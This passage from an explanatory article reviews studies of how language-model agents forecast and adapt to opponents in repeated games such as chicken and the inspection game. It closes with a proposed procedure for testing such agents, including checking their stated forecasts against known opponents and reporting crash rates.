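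An agent would need more accurate forecasts in chicken than in hide-and-seek. In hide-and-seek, the best response changes when the opponent's probability of choosing an action crosses 50%, so a forecast of 60% leads to the same choice as one of 95%. In the running example of chicken, the threshold is 10%. An error of 0.059 means a typical miss of about 24 percentage points, and even with the true belief, GPT-5.4's typical miss was about 12. A model that misses by that much couldn't reliably tell a driver who goes straight 5% of the time from one who does so 15% of the time.

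### Better payoffs from wrong predictions

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested social chain-of-thought in the inspection game. The model plays an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does best by predicting the employer's choice and adapting to it. The employer was a program that tracked the employee's choices and accounted for how its own past choices would shape the employee's expectations. Each run lasted 150 rounds.

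| Model | Average payoff, choosing directly | Average payoff, predicting first | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Worse than chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | About chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Better than chance |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Not tested | Not tested |

People averaged about 27. Predicting first helped all three models that tried it, but only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than a coin toss. Gemini's payoff rose by more than half even though its predictions were wrong more often than right.

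Making a prediction in each round, even a bad one, may have helped mainly by breaking a habit that the employer could exploit. Without the prediction step, DeepSeek worked in only 1.4% of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 4.8%, so the employer could easily learn that they would shirk. With it, those rates rose to about 40% and 47%. Across the groups of models and people, those that switched actions more often also tended to earn more. Sohail and colleagues instead attribute the improvement to better reasoning about the opponent, which fits GPT-4.1 but is hard to reconcile with Gemini's predictions.

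They also compared the models' choices with several theories of how players learn. With the prediction step, Gemini's choices best fitted "influence play", in which a player considers how its own actions will change the opponent's behaviour. A player whose predictions are worse than chance can hardly judge that effect well. A good fit shows that a theory describes the choices better than its rivals, but not that the model performs the theory's calculation.

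GPT-5 gives the best evidence of adaptation without a special prompt. Influence play also fitted its choices best in the inspection game, although simulations based on it switched actions less often than GPT-5 did. In rock-paper-scissors against programs with three depths of reasoning, GPT-5 earned more than people did at every depth. Its payoff rose as the programs reasoned more deeply, while payoffs for people and DeepSeek fell. When DeepSeek predicted its opponent's move before choosing, its payoff fell less steeply but was no higher overall.

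Sohail and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 tracked how deeply its opponents were reasoning. They inferred this by fitting a theory to its choices, without asking GPT-5 what it expected the opponent to do. Under that theory, adapting to the right depth was only weakly correlated with a player's score, and none of the correlations was statistically reliable.

Both studies therefore found that a model can play better without forecasting accurately. They reached different conclusions about how well the strongest models understand their opponents, but they measured different things. Sohail and colleagues showed that GPT-5 adapted its choices to the opponent, whereas Xie and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's stated beliefs with the truth and found them inaccurate. A model could adapt its choices and still state inaccurate beliefs, for example by reacting to patterns in the history that it can't turn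 into an accurate probability. Testing GPT-5.4's choices and stated forecasts in the same live matches, against opponents for which simple reactions fail, would help settle the question.

The benefit of predicting first was also less consistent in hide-and-seek. Xie and colleagues asked models to name the opponent's strategy, its next action and the best reply before acting. This raised GPT-5.4's average against ToM2 by 9 points per match when it was the hider, but brought no clear gain when it was the seeker. Qwen2.5-32B lost about 27 points per match as seeker against the win-stay, lose-shift opponent, which a player could have beaten simply by alternating.

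### Planning beyond the next round

Kang analyses a further limit of agents that predict only the next action, which is that they ignore how the other player will react later. Such an agent won't cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is the best response in every single round and only later reactions give a player reason to cooperate. In chicken, two such agents can keep taking turns to yield, but they can't both keep yielding, because each round of turn-taking is an equilibrium of the single-round game and mutual yielding is not.

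Kang's main theorem covers agents that forecast the opponent's whole strategy, including how it responds to what they do. Kang argues that language models behave less like exact calculators of best responses than like agents that act on one sampled guess at a time. In what Kang calls posterior-sampling best response, an agent does the following:

1. It keeps a list of strategies the opponent might be using and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule.
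2. It draws one strategy at random, according to those probabilities.
3. It plans the rest of the game as if the opponent were certain to follow that strategy.

An agent can do worse by acting on a single guess. The earlier agent, which gives a 20% chance to the stubborn type of driver and an 80% chance to the accommodating type, should yield. If it instead samples one type and responds only to the next round, it goes straight 80% of the time and scores an average of 0.96 less than it would by yielding. After it has seen the other driver yield once, the loss falls below 0.01. Kang proves that, with payoffs scaled between 0 and 1, the loss can't exceed the probability that two independent draws would pick different strategies. That probability approaches zero as the agent becomes more certain.

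The theorem states that agents of this kind eventually come as close as one likes to a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the repeated game. It rests on several assumptions:

- The game continues indefinitely and everyone sees every action. In the basic version, the agents also know the payoffs.
- The game is not one of Norman's MM* games. Chicken meets this condition.
- Each agent's list is finite and includes the opponent's true strategy. This is a form of Kalai and Lehrer's grain of truth.
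- As play continues, the evidence rules out every strategy on the list that would call for a different plan from the true one.
- The agents actually carry out the plans they select.

As with Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, the assumption about the list is hard to meet when the opponent is another learner. The theorem also doesn't limit how long the agents take to reach an equilibrium or determine which one they reach.

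Kang tested the idea with copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, an open-weight model, in five games: the battle of the sexes, the prisoner's dilemma, and games about price promotions, helping someone who may not work, and selling goods of uncertain quality. The tests did not include chicken. Kang compared choosing directly, social chain-of-thought and posterior sampling in 20 runs per game. The scores cover only rounds 190 to 200.

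| Test | Choosing directly | Social chain-of-thought | Posterior sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions fit any of the listed equilibria | 100% in four games, 0% in one | 100% in all five | 100% in all five |
| Actions fit a cooperative pattern named in the prompt | 0% in all five | 0% in all five | 99.5% to 100% |
| Same pattern, with payoffs hidden and only noisy rewards visible | 0% to 10% | 0% to 15% | 73% to 79% |

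Predicting one step ahead was enough for the agents to reach some equilibrium, as the theory suggests, but they followed the named pattern reliably only with posterior sampling. The theory doesn't explain why social chain-of-thought scored 0% in the battle of the sexes. Both cooperative patterns that Kang describes for that game consist of single-round equilibria, so agents that look one step ahead could have kept to either.

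In Kang's implementation of the posterior-sampling agents, the language model picked the opponent's presumed strategy from a short list, and a separate procedure simulated possible plans against that strategy and chose the best. Kang also told the agents which cooperative pattern to expect. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can follow a long-term arrangement when it is given a planner and a favourable expectation, but not whether it could find one by itself. Every match was between copies of the same agent, so the experiment also doesn't show how the agents would treat a stubborn partner.

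### A test procedure

A first test of whether an agent models its opponent in chicken is to change only the opponent's payoffs. The two altered games described earlier do this by making going straight dominant for B in one and yielding dominant in the other. An agent playing as A that predicts B's choice from B's incentives should yield in the first game and go straight in the second.

The assessor should repeat each game with different labels, a different order of options and a different story. *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-3.5 changed its play when the story changed but not when the game did. It also found that GPT-4 responded more to the game, though it seemed to sort games into two broad groups and ignore finer differences. The standard games it compared, such as the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, differ in both players' payoffs. An agent could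 tell them apart by looking at its own payoffs, so the assessor should hold those fixed.

The tester can also change the payoffs during a match. B yields for 20 rounds, so that A learns to go straight, and then the tester tells both players that B is now driving the tank. If A reasons from B's payoffs, it yields immediately. If A repeats whatever has worked, or only counts B's past actions, it goes straight and crashes.

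Next, score the agent's forecasts against opponents whose probabilities are known. Include drivers on both sides of the 10% threshold, one who alternates, and one who learns. Before each round, ask for the probability that the other driver will go straight, and compare the answers with two simple alternatives: a constant guess and the frequency of past actions. The squared error alone is not enough, as these cases from the running example show:

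| True probability of going straight | Forecast | Squared error | Action based on forecast | Average loss from that action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.20 | Yield | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.20 | Go straight | 4 |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.01 | Go straight | 0.5 |

The first two forecasts are equally inaccurate, but only the second leads to the wrong action. The third is much more accurate and still leads to the wrong action. Along with the forecast error, an assessor should report how often the forecast falls on the wrong side of the threshold and how much payoff the agent loses as a result.

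Asking for a forecast can change how an agent plays, as social chain-of-thought shows, so the assessor should run the live matches with and without the question. If the agent plays well only when asked for a forecast, the designer has to build that question into the released product.

The tester can then tell the agent the true probability that the other driver will go straight. If the agent's choices improve, it was having trouble turning the history into a forecast. If it still goes straight when told that the probability is 30%, the problem lies in how it responds to forecasts. The test should also include some false probabilities. An agent that yields whether the prompt gives 2% or 60% isn't using the number, even if yielding happens to be the right choice against that opponent.

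After these separate checks, the agent can play whole matches against copies of itself, agents from other developers, a driver who always yields and one who never does. Matches against copies matter because an agent that forecasts fixed opponents well can still crash repeatedly into another learner. Testers should record whether the prompts give the copies different roles, which they could use to decide who goes first. Against the driver who never yields, testers can count the crashes before the agent gives way, then check whether it tries going first again if the driver later starts to yield.

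The results for every pairing should include the crash rate beside the average payoff. The two counting agents described earlier crash in one round out of ten, but the average alone would make them look as safe as an agent that always gives way to a bully and never crashes.

Short tests can miss rare crashes. Two agents that play the mixed equilibrium crash in 1% of rounds, so they have about a 61% chance of finishing a 50-round match without a crash. If the crash rate is constant, it takes about 300 rounds without a crash to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. Learning agents often crash most at the beginning, so the assessor should report the early rounds separately. A score taken only from rounds 190 to 200, as in Kang's experiments, would miss every earlier crash.
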